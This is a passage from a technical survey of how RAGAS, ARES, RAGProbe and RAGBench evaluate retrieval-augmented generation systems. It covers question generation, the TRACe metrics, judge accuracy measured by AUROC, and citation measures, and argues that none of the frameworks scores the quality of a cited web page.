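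In RAGProbe's tests, Quivr failed 17 to 20 per cent of the simple questions and Rag-stack 70 to 77 per cent, but both failed every combined question. The combined questions would not help a developer choose between the two systems, though a developer already using Quivr would learn from them that it needs a step to split such questions up. RAGProbe is therefore better at finding weaknesses in one system than at ranking several.

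Counting failures can also exaggerate how many problems a test has found, because one underlying fault can cause many failures. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) treats two failed questions as signs of the same fault if the search returned nearly the same passages for both. This rule would not help much with Quivr. The search returns different passages for combined questions on different subjects, so the rule would count many faults even if one missing step caused all the failures.

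Their main proposal is chunk coverage, which is the share of passages in a corpus that at least one test question retrieves:

Chunk coverage = passages retrieved at least once ÷ all passages in the corpus

If every question in a test retrieves the same three passages out of 100, coverage is 3 per cent, however good the scores. Coverage does not measure whether answers are right, but it can help a developer decide which questions to write or run next. On five medical and financial datasets, choosing questions that reached new passages brought coverage to half its maximum 1.7 times faster than choosing at random. It also revealed distinct faults earlier, improving the standard measure of early detection by 10 to 25 per cent. Maximum coverage was low on the four financial datasets, where even thousands of existing questions reached only 13 to 38 per cent of the passages. RAGProbe's test used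 ten documents per corpus, so it covered very little by this standard.

### Questions that need more than one passage

RAGProbe's fifth scenario joins unrelated questions, so the system never has to combine facts from different documents. More recent generators are meant to produce questions that require this. The prompt in *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) requires questions that take at least two passages to answer. Each question must also make sense to someone who has not seen the passages, and it normally has to name a person, company, event or similar. The question about "the album" would break this rule.

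In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) combined this idea with RAGProbe's sixth scenario. They collected recent news and research articles on the topics of two existing corpora. A language model then wrote questions from groups of two to six passages, at least one of which came from outside the corpus. For each question, the software retrieved the ten most relevant passages in the corpus, and a model checked that they were not enough to answer it. This is a stronger test of refusal than "Explain quantum mechanics?", because the corpus contains related material that might lead a system to guess.

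When GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o wrote the answers, a judge accepted at most 28 per cent of the responses. Between 12 and 19 per cent of the responses matched the expected answer even though the corpus lacked the necessary evidence, so the models could probably answer some of the questions from their training.

Liu and colleagues also measured how often a model could reach the answer without connecting the passages. Such shortcuts accounted for up to 96.7 per cent of models' performance on MultiHop-RAG, an older set of questions meant to need several documents, but at most 23.6 per cent on the new questions. A question written from two documents therefore does not necessarily test whether a system can combine them.

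### Later tools for finding failures and their causes

The closest successor to RAGProbe is *RAG-TESTER* (Maiztegui, Ayerdi and colleagues, 2026), a tool from Mondragon University. It has a model write questions from the passages that a readability formula rates hardest to read, and questions that the document cannot answer. Further questions cover parts of the document that the others left out. The team compared the tool with a plain version of the same generator on 60 PDF files and 24 combinations of language and embedding models, running 72,000 tests with each version.

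The more elaborate method found 21,633 failures and the plain one 20,293, a gain of only 6.6 per cent. With OpenAI's models the gain was 25 per cent, but with open models the plain method found slightly more failures. Llama 3.2, the weakest model, accounted for the open models' result. It may have benefited from the unanswerable questions, because a system that understands little and says it does not know answers those correctly.

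The choice of documents mattered far more than how the questions were written. Half the PDFs were real files from the internet, and GPT-5 Nano generated the rest. The real files produced 64 per cent more failures, which supports RAGProbe's approach of generating questions from the developer's own documents.

Maiztegui and colleagues also checked their judge, which RAGProbe does not report doing. Four larger language models reviewed 382 answers that the judge had failed, and people decided the six cases on which the models disagreed. Of these failures, 74 (19.4 per cent) were false alarms. The check did not measure how many real failures the judge had missed. If RAGProbe's evaluator makes similar errors, some of its failure rates are too high, and a developer should read a sample of the failed answers before changing the system.

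The next step is to find the cause. RAGProbe suggests a standard fix for each scenario, such as rewriting the query when combined questions fail, but it takes these fixes from the literature and does not test them. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) examine the passages at each stage. They list 16 types of error and assign each to splitting, retrieval, re-ranking or generation. In one example, the search missed a passage about typhoons because the software had split the document in a way that left the passage referring to the Philippines only as "the country".

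Their automatic classifier chose the same stage as human annotators for 57.8 per cent of 377 wrong answers. Always blaming retrieval, the most common cause, would have matched the annotators for 43 per cent, so the classifier's verdict on a single answer is not reliable. Its totals were still useful. After they pointed to splitting and retrieval, Leung and colleagues split the documents by sentence and passed more passages to the model, and wrong answers to 3,108 questions fell from 832 to 534.

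### Wrong references and dead links

Before running the automated test, Sivasothy and colleagues tried their scenarios by hand on the same five systems. One of their three grades, "Partial", meant that the answer was correct but its references were not. Danswer received this grade for the question that drew on several documents and for the unanswerable one. The automated version has no such grade and no criteria for references, so a correct answer with the wrong references passes.

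A later paper, *KohakuRAG* (2026), keeps this distinction when it analyses the errors of the RAG system it describes. It counts answers with the right value but the wrong references as errors, in a separate category called "reference mismatch".

When Sivasothy and colleagues downloaded the MS MARCO documents for RAGProbe's test, they also left out web addresses that no longer worked. This was reasonable, because nobody can write a question from a missing page, but the test therefore did not cover what a system does with a source that has disappeared.

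Carmel and colleagues were more selective about the web pages they generated questions from. A language model scored each page from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including whether it was credible and out of date, and they discarded pages with poor scores. The filter applied only to the pages used for writing questions, so the competing systems could still retrieve any page in the collection. Their scores did not depend on the credibility of the pages they retrieved.

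## Labelled examples and the four measures of RAGBench

RAGAS, ARES and RAGProbe all use a model to judge answers, and a developer needs labelled answers to find out which judge is most accurate. In 2024 most research groups built their own small test sets, so nobody could compare the results. Friel and colleagues meant RAGBench to be a common set. Each example has a question, the passages for it, an answer and GPT-4's labels. About three quarters of the examples are for training judges, and the rest are for tuning and testing them.

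### Twelve datasets in five fields

The questions and documents come from existing datasets:

| Field | Dataset | Documents | Who wrote the questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | TAT-QA | Financial reports | Finance experts | 32,400 |
| Finance | FinQA | Earnings reports | Experts | 15,900 |
| Biomedical | PubMedQA | Research abstracts | Software, from article titles | 24,500 |
| Biomedical | CovidQA | Research papers | Experts | 3,500 |
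| General | HotpotQA | Wikipedia | Crowd workers | 5,300 |
| General | MS MARCO | Web pages | Users of the search engine Bing | 5,300 |
| General | HAGRID | Wikipedia | Expert annotators | 3,600 |
| General | ExpertQA | Google search results | Specialists in science, arts and law | 2,000 |
| Legal | CUAD | Commercial contracts | Lawyers | 2,500 |
| Customer support | DelucionQA | A Jeep manual | A language model, with human filtering | 1,900 |
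| Customer support | TechQA | IBM technical notes | Users of IBM's forums | 1,800 |
| Customer support | EManual | A Samsung television manual | Annotators | 1,300 |

TAT-QA, PubMedQA and FinQA make up 73 per cent of the examples, so a judge trained on all of RAGBench learns mostly from financial tables and medical abstracts. The two web datasets, MS MARCO and ExpertQA, account for about 7 per cent. Their labels cover relevance and use but do not rate web pages as sources.

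Most questions come with three to ten passages, but each CUAD question comes with one whole contract of up to 11,000 tokens. For HotpotQA, Friel and colleagues cut the context to four passages but kept the one containing the answer, so that part of the benchmark includes few failed searches.

Friel and colleagues discarded the original answers in ten of the datasets and had GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku write new ones (only Haiku for the contracts, which were too long for GPT-3.5). HAGRID and ExpertQA already had answers from language models. The researchers wanted some unsupported answers, so their prompt did not tell the models to keep to the passages. About 16 per cent of the answers in CovidQA, 13 per cent in MS MARCO and 12 per cent in ExpertQA were unsupported, but only about 1 per cent in CUAD, FinQA and TAT-QA.

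### Relevance, utilization, completeness and adherence

Friel and colleagues call their four measures TRACe, after uTilization, Relevance, Adherence and Completeness. Let *R* be the text in the context that helps to answer the question, and *U* the text that the model used for its answer. Then:

Relevance = length of *R* ÷ length of the context

Utilization = length of *U* ÷ length of the context

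Completeness = length of the text in both *R* and *U* ÷ length of *R*

Adherence = yes if the context supports every part of the answer, otherwise no

Length can be measured in characters, tokens or sentences, and the RAGBench labels use sentences. Relevance is close to the original RAGAS context relevance, and adherence is a yes-or-no version of faithfulness.

The context for the rice question has 20 sentences. Suppose the labeller marks 8 as relevant, two more than the judge did in the RAGAS example, because RAGBench counts a sentence as relevant if any part of it is useful. The answer used 6 of the 20 sentences, and 4 of those were relevant. The other two were about chilling rice within an hour, which the question did not ask about.

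| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 8/20 | 0.40 |
| Utilization | 6/20 | 0.30 |
| Completeness | 4/8 | 0.50 |
| Adherence | One claim of four, about frozen rice, has no support | No |

Completeness cannot exceed utilization divided by relevance, here 0.30/0.40 = 0.75, because an answer that used six sentences cannot cover eight relevant ones. Multiplying completeness by relevance and dividing by utilization gives the share of the used text that was relevant, here 0.50 × 0.40 ÷ 0.30 = 0.67. TRACe does not measure this share separately, although it would help identify answers that are off-topic.

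The scores are most useful in combination. Friel and colleagues suggest the first three diagnoses below, and the last two follow from the definitions:

| Scores | What they point to |
|---|---|
| Low relevance, low utilization | The search returns too much text |
| High relevance, low utilization | The model neglects useful text |
| High relevance, high utilization, low completeness | The model builds its answer on the wrong parts of the context |
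| Low relevance, high completeness | The model finds what it needs, but the developer pays for text it does not need |
| High completeness, low adherence | The model uses the relevant text and adds claims of its own |

A low score is not always a fault, though. If the four relevant sentences missing from the rice answer explain which bacteria survive cooking, a cook may not need them. An answer can also score high when the search missed something. None of the retrieved passages mentions that reheated rice must be steaming hot, which lowers context recall but not completeness, because completeness counts only what the search returned.

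A utilization score also does not show that the model used a passage. When Friel and colleagues applied TRACe to the 32 versions of their small test system, eight versions gave the model only the question. The labeller still compared those answers with the retrieved passages, and average utilization was 0.35. When an embedding search retrieved two passages, GPT-4o scored 0.53 without seeing them and 0.52 when a detailed prompt included them. It knew enough from training to write answers that resembled the passages. Adherence did separate the two versions, as 87 per cent of answers were unsupported without the passages and 10 per cent with them.

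The test gave more sensible results for search settings. With two passages per question, average relevance was 0.75 to 0.83 for embedding search and 0.62 to 0.66 for a keyword method. With four passages, it fell to 0.53 to 0.61 for embedding search and 0.43 to 0.49 for the keyword method. Average completeness rose from 0.58 to 0.77 when the detailed prompt also asked GPT-4o to reason step by step.

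### How GPT-4 labelled the examples

Friel and colleagues split the passages and the answer into sentences and gave each sentence a short code. They then asked GPT-4 to list the codes of the relevant sentences and of those used in the answer, and to state which passage sentences supported each sentence of the answer. They also asked it to explain its reasoning and give a verdict on the whole answer.

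GPT-4 judged whether the whole answer was supported and whether each sentence was, which helped to catch errors. If it called an answer supported but found no support for one of its sentences, the software asked again, up to three times. Fewer than 2 per cent of examples still had conflicting labels after that, mostly because a sentence was only partly supported. Friel and colleagues treated such sentences as unsupported.

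The instructions let GPT-4 count some sentences as supported without a matching passage, including transitions, admissions that the passages lack the answer, arithmetic and well-known facts. GPT-4 could have accepted the claim about frozen rice as a well-known fact, whereas a strict RAGAS judge would reject it.

Such details may have a large effect on the labels. In *Luna*, Belyi, Friel and colleagues (2024) used the same twelve datasets, answer-writing models and labeller (GPT-4 Turbo), but found 5 per cent of the finance answers and 6 per cent of the legal ones unsupported, against about 1 per cent in RAGBench. The exemption for arithmetic may explain part of the difference in finance, where many answers are calculations.

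The 32-version test also shows that GPT-4's relevance labels were inconsistent. The versions fell into groups of eight that used the same search method and number of passages, so each group retrieved the same text for the same 100 questions. GPT-4 was instructed to ignore the answer when marking relevance, so the average relevance should have been identical within each group, but it varied by 0.04 to 0.08. The labels for single examples must vary more, since averaging over 100 questions cancels out some of the errors.

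### A human check on one car manual

The original DelucionQA included human labels for each sentence of its answers about the Jeep, so Friel and colleagues had GPT-4 label the same answers and compared the two sets of labels. Relevance and utilization had no human labels, so they labelled 40 examples themselves.

| Measure | Examples | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence, all answers | Over 421 | 0.83 | 76% |
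| Adherence, after exclusions | 421 | 0.96 | 93% |
| Utilization, by sentence | 40 | 0.92 | 94% |
| Relevance, by sentence | 40 | 0.76 | 78% |

F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high. For relevance, precision is the share of the sentences GPT-4 marked relevant that the people also marked, and recall is the share of the sentences the people marked relevant that GPT-4 also marked.

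The annotators labelled each sentence "Supported", "Conflicted" or "Neither". Friel and colleagues removed every answer with a "Neither" sentence before calculating the adherence figure they emphasise, 0.96. They had noticed that many "Neither" sentences were harmless, such as "Here are the steps:", or correctly reported that the manual lacked the information. But "Neither" is also the right label for a claim that the manual does not mention, like the one about frozen rice. After the exclusions, the only unsupported answers left were those that contradicted the manual, which are probably easier to detect.

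An F1 of 0.96 with an accuracy of 93 per cent also implies that most of the remaining answers were supported, and that the F1 measures how well GPT-4 recognised supported answers. If 85 per cent were supported, a labeller that marked every answer as supported would have an F1 of 0.92. The result therefore doesn't show how many unsupported answers GPT-4 catches.

The relevance labels are the weakest, with more than a fifth of sentences labelled differently, and their errors affect the completeness scores. Friel and colleagues argue that relevance is hard to judge because most retrieved text is on the right subject, so the judge must work out the answer before deciding which sentences contribute to it.

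Nobody checked GPT-4's labels against human labels for contracts, financial tables or medical papers. Friel and colleagues ran a second test on mock systems from the ARES study. GPT-4's labels ranked these systems well, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 1.00 for adherence and 0.87 to 1.00 for relevance when a single relevant sentence was enough to count. But the systems drew on Wikipedia, and the ARES results had already shown that a judge that makes many errors can rank such systems correctly.

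More recent evidence suggests that the agreement on the car manual is not typical. For *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) collected 3,224 answers based partly on MS MARCO and the COVID-19 questions that RAGBench also uses. Up to six people labelled each sentence. A large commercial model from 2024 was right 74.9 per cent of the time when it labelled the same answers. That figure may understate how well GPT-4 did on RAGBench, because Chen and colleagues picked questions that were likely to produce errors. People also found the answers hard to label, and single annotators were right about 77 per cent of the time.

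A model judge was worse at detecting unsupported answers when contexts were long, with its F1 falling from 0.71 for contexts under 1,000 characters to 0.62 for those over 5,000. Contracts in CUAD can be several times longer than that, so the legal labels deserve particular caution.

### Comparing evaluators by AUROC

Friel and colleagues tested how well four evaluators detect unsupported answers: GPT-3.5 given the labelling prompt, RAGAS, TruLens (another library that prompts a general-purpose model) and a DeBERTa model they trained on RAGBench. The ARES judges are also based on DeBERTa, but here one model produces all four TRACe measures at once for every field.

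RAGBench scores the evaluators by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unsupported answers caught against the share of supported answers wrongly flagged, at every possible cut-off for the suspicion score. The area under it equals the probability that a random unsupported answer gets a higher suspicion score than a random supported one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

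Suppose an evaluator gives two unsupported answers suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three supported answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each unsupported answer with each supported one gives six pairs. The unsupported answer has the higher score in all but one of them, the pair with 0.4 for the unsupported answer and 0.6 for the supported one, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

These are the results for RAGBench:

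| Dataset | GPT-3.5 | RAGAS | TruLens | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| CovidQA | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| HotpotQA | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| MS MARCO | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| HAGRID | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| ExpertQA | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| DelucionQA | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| EManual | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| TechQA | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
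| FinQA | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| TAT-QA | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| CUAD | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

DeBERTa scored highest on 11 of the 12 datasets, and its lead was statistically significant on 10. RAGAS scored highest on the other, DelucionQA. DeBERTa's best result was on ExpertQA and its second-worst was on MS MARCO. Both are web datasets.

These figures can mislead where unsupported answers are rare. If 1 per cent of the 508 test answers about contracts are unsupported, the AUROC for CUAD is calculated from only about five unsupported answers. An evaluator with a good AUROC can also raise many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 finance answers are unsupported, a yes-or-no evaluator that catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the supported answers has an AUROC of 0.80. It would flag 8 unsupported answers and 198 supported ones.

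DeBERTa did not have the same lead on relevance. Friel and colleagues measured how far each evaluator's score was from the labelled one, using root mean squared error, a kind of average that gives large errors more weight. DeBERTa's error ranged from 0.08 to 0.27 and was the lowest, or tied for lowest, on seven datasets. RAGAS did best on CovidQA, both finance datasets and the contracts dataset. TruLens had large errors on every dataset, from 0.45 to 0.79.

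### A judge tested on its teacher's labels

Friel and colleagues trained DeBERTa on GPT-4's labels and then tested it on GPT-4 labels from the same prompt and datasets, so it could score well by learning GPT-4's mistakes. The other three evaluators had no such training, and RAGAS ran on GPT-3.5, a weaker model than GPT-4.

Belyi and colleagues help to separate these effects by testing a similar judge, Luna, on both kinds of labels. Luna is a DeBERTa model trained only on GPT-4 Turbo's labels for the twelve datasets. The researchers also tested it on RAGTruth, which people labelled.

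| Evaluator | AUROC on GPT-4 Turbo's labels | F1 on RAGTruth's human labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.00 (by definition) | 63.4 |
| Luna | 0.80 | 65.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.66 | 52.9 |
| RAGAS | 0.61 | 52.0 |
| TruLens | 0.56 | 60.4 |
| Llama 2 13B, trained on RAGTruth | – | 78.7 |

The columns use different measures, so only the order within each column can be compared. On human labels, Luna was about as good as the GPT-4 Turbo prompt, and TruLens moved from last place to well above RAGAS. A model trained on RAGTruth itself beat them all. These results do not support ranking RAGAS above TruLens, but they do support the claim that a small trained judge can match a much larger model. That made Luna attractive in 2024, because it was far cheaper to run.

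Chen and colleagues measured how much higher language models score as judges when the labels come from another language model instead of people. A judge prompted with a few labelled examples had an F1 of 0.93 on model labels and 0.69 on human labels for the same answers. The gap was much smaller for a detector they had trained on human labels, which had an F1 of 0.71 on model labels and 0.66 on human labels.

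Training on a model's labels did little harm by comparison. When Chen and colleagues trained the detector on those labels instead, its F1 on human labels fell only from 0.66 to 0.64. This is one detector on one dataset, but it suggests that RAGBench is more useful for training judges than for testing them. Belyi and colleagues similarly assume that having many cheap labels outweighs the noise in them.

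A trained evaluator still needs examples from the field it is used in. When Belyi and colleagues trained Luna on only part of the general and biomedical data, its AUROC barely changed on customer support (from 0.76 to 0.74) and contracts (from 0.78 to 0.79). On finance it fell from 0.82 to 0.64, because the training data had contained no tables.

### Results since 2024

The evaluators in the RAGBench comparison are now old, although Friel and colleagues revised the paper in January 2025. Newer general-purpose models have overtaken small trained DeBERTa-type judges on at least one benchmark. In *SIRIN* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.89 on the three parts of RAGTruth with no training examples. Small trained classifiers reached 0.80 to 0.82 on question answering and only 0.62 to 0.63 on summaries. Training still helps if the model is larger. Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters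 reached 0.92 to 0.94 after training on RAGTruth, though Yu and colleagues found many errors that the dataset's original labels did not mark.

A trained judge can do much worse on datasets it wasn't trained on. *RAGognizer* (2026) compares detectors on four question-answering datasets, including RAGTruth. LettuceDetect, which was trained on RAGTruth, had an AUROC of 0.92 there and 0.61 to 0.77 on the other three. A judge trained on RAGBench is likely to show a similar drop.

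Developers and researchers still use RAGBench. CAMEL-AI, an open-source library for building agents, includes it as a ready-made test that runs RAGAS metrics and compares them with the RAGBench labels. Its documentation calls these labels ground truth. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) mainly criticises RAGBench and similar frameworks for not systematically testing whether a system follows complex instructions. The passages can fully support an answer that still breaks a company's rules on format or on what to leave out.

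*Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests a new detector on the HotpotQA and DelucionQA parts of RAGBench. The detector checks each name, number and noun phrase in an answer against the passages. In one example, the passages give the heights of the mountains Masherbrum (7,821 metres) and Khunyang Chhish (7,823 metres). The answer copies both figures correctly but names Masherbrum as the taller, and the detector flags the error.

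On the two datasets, the new detector's AUROC was 0.78 to 0.88, depending on the language model it used, and RAGAS's was 0.74 to 0.78. The RAGAS figures are higher than in 2024, but Jia and colleagues used different models, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Jia and colleagues also describe the DelucionQA labels as human, which is true of the original dataset, but RAGBench has new answers labelled by GPT-4. If they used the RAGBench version, as they state, their DelucionQA scores measure agreement with GPT-4.

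## Why none of the four scores the quality of a cited page

Jin and colleagues briefly discuss RAGAS, ARES, RAGProbe and RAGBench. They accept that the frameworks measure whether an answer is faithful to a given context. That description does not quite fit RAGProbe, which compares the answer with an expected one and never looks at the context. Their objection is that none of the four evaluates the web pages an answer cites. They did not run the frameworks, so their claim depends on how the frameworks are built, which readers can check by listing the inputs each one takes.

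### What each framework takes in

A score cannot reflect information that the software never received. These are the inputs that each framework uses when it scores an answer:

| Framework | Inputs to the scores | Closest thing to information about the page |
|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | Question, passages, answer and, for some metrics, a reference answer | An optional ID for each passage |
| ARES | Question, passage, answer, and human labels to correct the average | None |
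| RAGProbe | Question, expected answer, the system's reply | Any links the reply happens to contain |
| RAGBench | Question, passages and answer, split into sentences | A short code for each sentence |

All of this is text, and none of it has to include a page's address, publisher, author or date. Ragas' *Schemas* lists the twelve fields that a single test example can hold, including the question, the answer, the reference answer, the retrieved passages, the correct passages, and the IDs of both sets of passages. Three others describe how a generated question was written, including the imagined user behind it. No field describes where a passage came from. The example in Ragas' *Evaluation Sample* notes that passages may come from a search engine, but the passage it uses is a single sentence about Paris, with no mention of the site that published it.

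Adding the missing details to the data would not change the standard scores. According to Ragas, the software removes every field that a built-in metric does not require before computing the score, and it reports an error if a metric requires a field outside a fixed list. An older page, Ragas' *Metrics*, codes each metric's inputs with four letters: *q* for the question, *a* for the answer, *c* for the context and *g* for the ground truth, meaning the reference answer. It has no letter for a source. Faithfulness, for example, has the code *qac*, and context recall has *qcg*.

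Ragas's ID-based context precision is a partial exception. An ID can be any piece of text, so a developer could use web addresses as IDs and give Ragas a list of the correct ones. The score would then be the share of retrieved addresses that are on the list. If the list left out unreliable pages, a search that avoided them would score higher, but the person who wrote the list would have judged the pages' quality, and Ragas would only match strings. It would also count any good page missing from the list as wrong, which would happen often on the open web.

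RAGAS has grown since 2023, but none of the metrics that come with the library rates a page as a source. The current release is 0.4.3, according to the library's download page, Ragas' *Supercharge Your LLM Application Evaluations*. Ragas' *List of available metrics* has eight entries for retrieval-augmented generation. Four are the core scores, and two extend the same ideas to images. Context entities recall is the share of the names in the reference answer that also appear in the context. Noise sensitivity detects wrong claims that the retrieved passages led the model to make. It comes closest to catching a bad page, but it uses the reference answer to determine which claims are wrong. Other groups of metrics cover agents and comparisons between two texts.

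### Three cases with leftover rice

In the rice example, suppose that only the top-ranked passage gives a storage time, and that the system's answer always repeats whatever time that passage states. The rest of the answer, the other four passages and the other two claims in the reference answer stay the same. Three things could be wrong with the page the top-ranked passage comes from.

A retrieved passage could come from a content farm, a site that publishes cheap articles in bulk to attract visitors from search engines. If a content farm had copied the food agency's passage word for word and the search had returned the copy, the judge would have received the same text. All the scores would then be the same, apart from random variation between runs, and using a better judge would not change that.

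The choice of site matters even though the advice is equally true on both, because a cook who doesn't know how long rice keeps has to judge the advice by who is giving it. The agency is also likely to correct its page if the advice changes, while the copy may stay as it is.

Alternatively, the page could contain a false claim, such as that cooked rice keeps for five days. If the answer repeats the claim, faithfulness is still 3/4 because the context supports it.

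Finally, the page could be outdated. Suppose the agency has cut its recommendation from three days to one, but the search returned the old page. The passage was correct when it was written, and a passage from the middle of a page has no date in it, since pages usually show their date at the top or in metadata. If the search had returned both versions, the context would support "three days" and "one day" equally well. A strict judge might lower the answer's score because the passages contradict each other, but it could not determine which one was current.

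The RAGAS scores depend on the reference answer as well as the page:

| Page ranked first | Storage time in the reference answer | Context precision | Context recall | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food agency, "one day" | One day | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Content farm, the same words | One day | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| False page, "five days" | One day | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| False page, "five days" | Five days, taken from the page | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
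| Outdated page, "three days" | One day | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Outdated page, "three days" | Three days, written before the change | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Faithfulness is the same in every row, and answer relevance would hardly change either.

ARES and RAGBench would not detect the problem. Both reject the rice answer because of the unsupported claim about frozen rice. Without that claim, a perfect ARES judge would accept the answer in every row, and so would GPT-4 if it followed RAGBench's instructions. RAGBench's relevance, utilization and completeness scores would also stay the same, because a sentence that gives a false storage time is still about storage time.

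### When a reference answer catches the error

The scores do fall in two rows of the table. In those rows the reference answer gives the right storage time and the page does not, so the passage ranked first no longer helps the judge reach the reference answer. Only the passages ranked third and fourth are useful, so context precision is (1/3 + 2/4)/2 = 0.42. The context supports only one of the three claims in the reference, the one about reheating, so context recall is 1/3.

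A developer could easily misread these scores, because they would be the same if the first passage had been about knives. The developer would probably conclude that the search had missed the right text and fetch more passages, which would leave the false page in place.

The reference also can reveal errors only in the claims it covers, and it does not cover the advice to chill rice within an hour. If the page had given the limit as six hours and the answer had repeated it, none of the three scores would have changed.

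RAGProbe depends on its expected answer in the same way. It can catch a false page if the expected answer did not come from that page.

### How an error gets into the answer key

In both ARES and RAGProbe, a language model writes questions and answers from the developer's own documents. If one of them is a false page about rice, the model may write the question "How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge?" with the answer "Five days". A system that retrieves the false page and repeats it then passes the test, while one that finds a better page and answers "one day" fails.

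These frameworks' filters keep such questions because they check only whether a search finds the original passage, and a false page about storing rice is as easy to find as a true one.

In ARES, the error also affects the training of the judges. If a passage says five days, the contradictory answer used as a negative example could be "One day". The faithfulness judge should learn to reject that answer, but the same example would also teach the answer relevance judge to reject it, even though it is true and relevant.

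The human labellers in ARES judge whether the passage is relevant, whether it supports the answer and whether the answer addresses the question, but not whether the passage is true. If the passage and the answer both say "five days", a labeller should mark the answer as faithful even if that figure is wrong. Prediction-powered inference then corrects the judge's average towards these labels, so the corrected score does not measure truth either, even though the labels are accurate.

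Ragas' *General Purpose Metrics* includes an example with a wrong reference answer. The system answers that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the reference answer places it in Egypt, and the judge rates their similarity from 0 to 5. A judge that follows this prompt should give the true answer a low score. The mistake is easy to spot here, but few people would notice a wrong storage time for rice among several hundred generated questions.

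The solution is to take the answer key from outside the collection the system searches. An expert can write the answers, or the developer can generate them from a source they trust, such as the agency's current advice. Checking whether several pages agree takes less work but is less reliable, because a false claim that one site copied from another will seem to have two sources.

### Citation support is a separate check

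Many tools test whether a cited page backs the sentence that cites it, and it would be easy to assume that they also test the quality of the page. Martin, Walden and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Through the MIRAGE*, define one of the more detailed measures, CiteF1, which combines two scores:

Citation precision = claims in the answer that their cited pages support ÷ all claims in the answer

Citation recall = claims in the reference answer that the answer also makes, in a sentence citing a page that supports them ÷ all claims in the reference answer

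CiteF1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

(The original formulas also allow partial support, so a claim can count as, for example, 0.7.)

Suppose the rice answer had these citations:

| Claim in the answer | Cited page | Does the page support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Cooked rice keeps for one day in the fridge | Food agency | Yes |
| It should go into the fridge within an hour | Food agency | Yes |
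| Nobody should reheat it more than once | University page on food poisoning | No |
| Frozen rice keeps for six months | Personal blog | No |

Citation precision is 2/4 = 0.50. Faithfulness is higher, at 0.75, because the blog in the context supports the claim about reheating, although the answer cites the wrong page for it. Citation recall is 1/3, because the answer makes two of the three claims in the reference but correctly cites only the one about storage time. CiteF1 is 2 × 0.50 × 0.33 ÷ 0.83 = 0.40.

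All three scores would be the same if the citations to the food agency led to the content farm's copy. If both the page and the answer wrongly said five days, citation precision would still be 0.50. Citation recall would fall to 0 with an independent reference answer, because the answer would no longer contain the correct storage time, but it would stay at 1/3 if the reference came from the false page. Citation measures therefore have the same problem with answer keys as the four frameworks.

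Different citation measures can also score the same sentence differently. Suppose an answer says to chill rice within an hour and reheat it only once, and cites both the agency's page and the blog, each of which supports half of the sentence. Martin and colleagues describe two older methods, ALCE and ARGUE, that score whole sentences. ALCE checks the sentence against the cited pages combined, so the sentence passes. ARGUE checks the whole sentence against each page separately, so it fails. CiteF1 splits the sentence into two claims and would count both as supported. ALCE also has a separate precision score, which penalises a citation if the sentence would have enough support without it.

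Martin and colleagues tested how well such scores match human judgement on RAGTIME, a TREC task in which systems write reports with citations from documents in several languages. They ranked the submitted systems by each automatic score and by human assessors' verdicts on whether the cited documents supported the sentences, then compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. Citation precision from CiteF1 reached 0.79 and ARGUE's sentence score 0.66, so about 90 and 83 per cent of pairs of systems were in the same order as in the human ranking. ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference text and does not use citations, reached 0.46. So some of the agreement probably arises because systems that write better reports also tend to cite better.

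A method can produce a good ranking even when its individual verdicts are unreliable, as the ARES tests also showed. Martin and colleagues tested several models on judging whether a source supports a claim. The most accurate on text, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, was right 73.3 per cent of the time. On video, citation precision agreed only weakly with human judgements of whether the videos supported the claims (0.27), and ALCE and ARGUE did not agree with them at all (−0.09 and −0.03).

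The four frameworks do little to check citations. RAGAS measures faithfulness against the whole context, so it gives the claim about reheating full credit whichever page the answer cites. Ragas' *Quoted spans metric* describes a newer metric in the library, which is meant to catch quotations missing from the evidence by computing the share of quoted phrases in the answer that appear word for word in the retrieved passages. It ignores capitalization and skips phrases of fewer than three words. But it searches all the passages, so a quotation from the blog passes even if the answer credits it to the food agency. An answer with no quotations scores 1.0. RAGBench's labels could be more useful, because GPT-4 recorded which passage sentences support each sentence of an answer, and a developer could compare that record with the answer's citations.

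### Closed collections that someone has already vetted

A company that answers customers' questions from its own manuals may not need a score for source quality, because someone has already chosen the documents and they all have the same publisher. Developers mostly used the four frameworks for systems of this kind, so leaving out source quality made sense and does them little harm.

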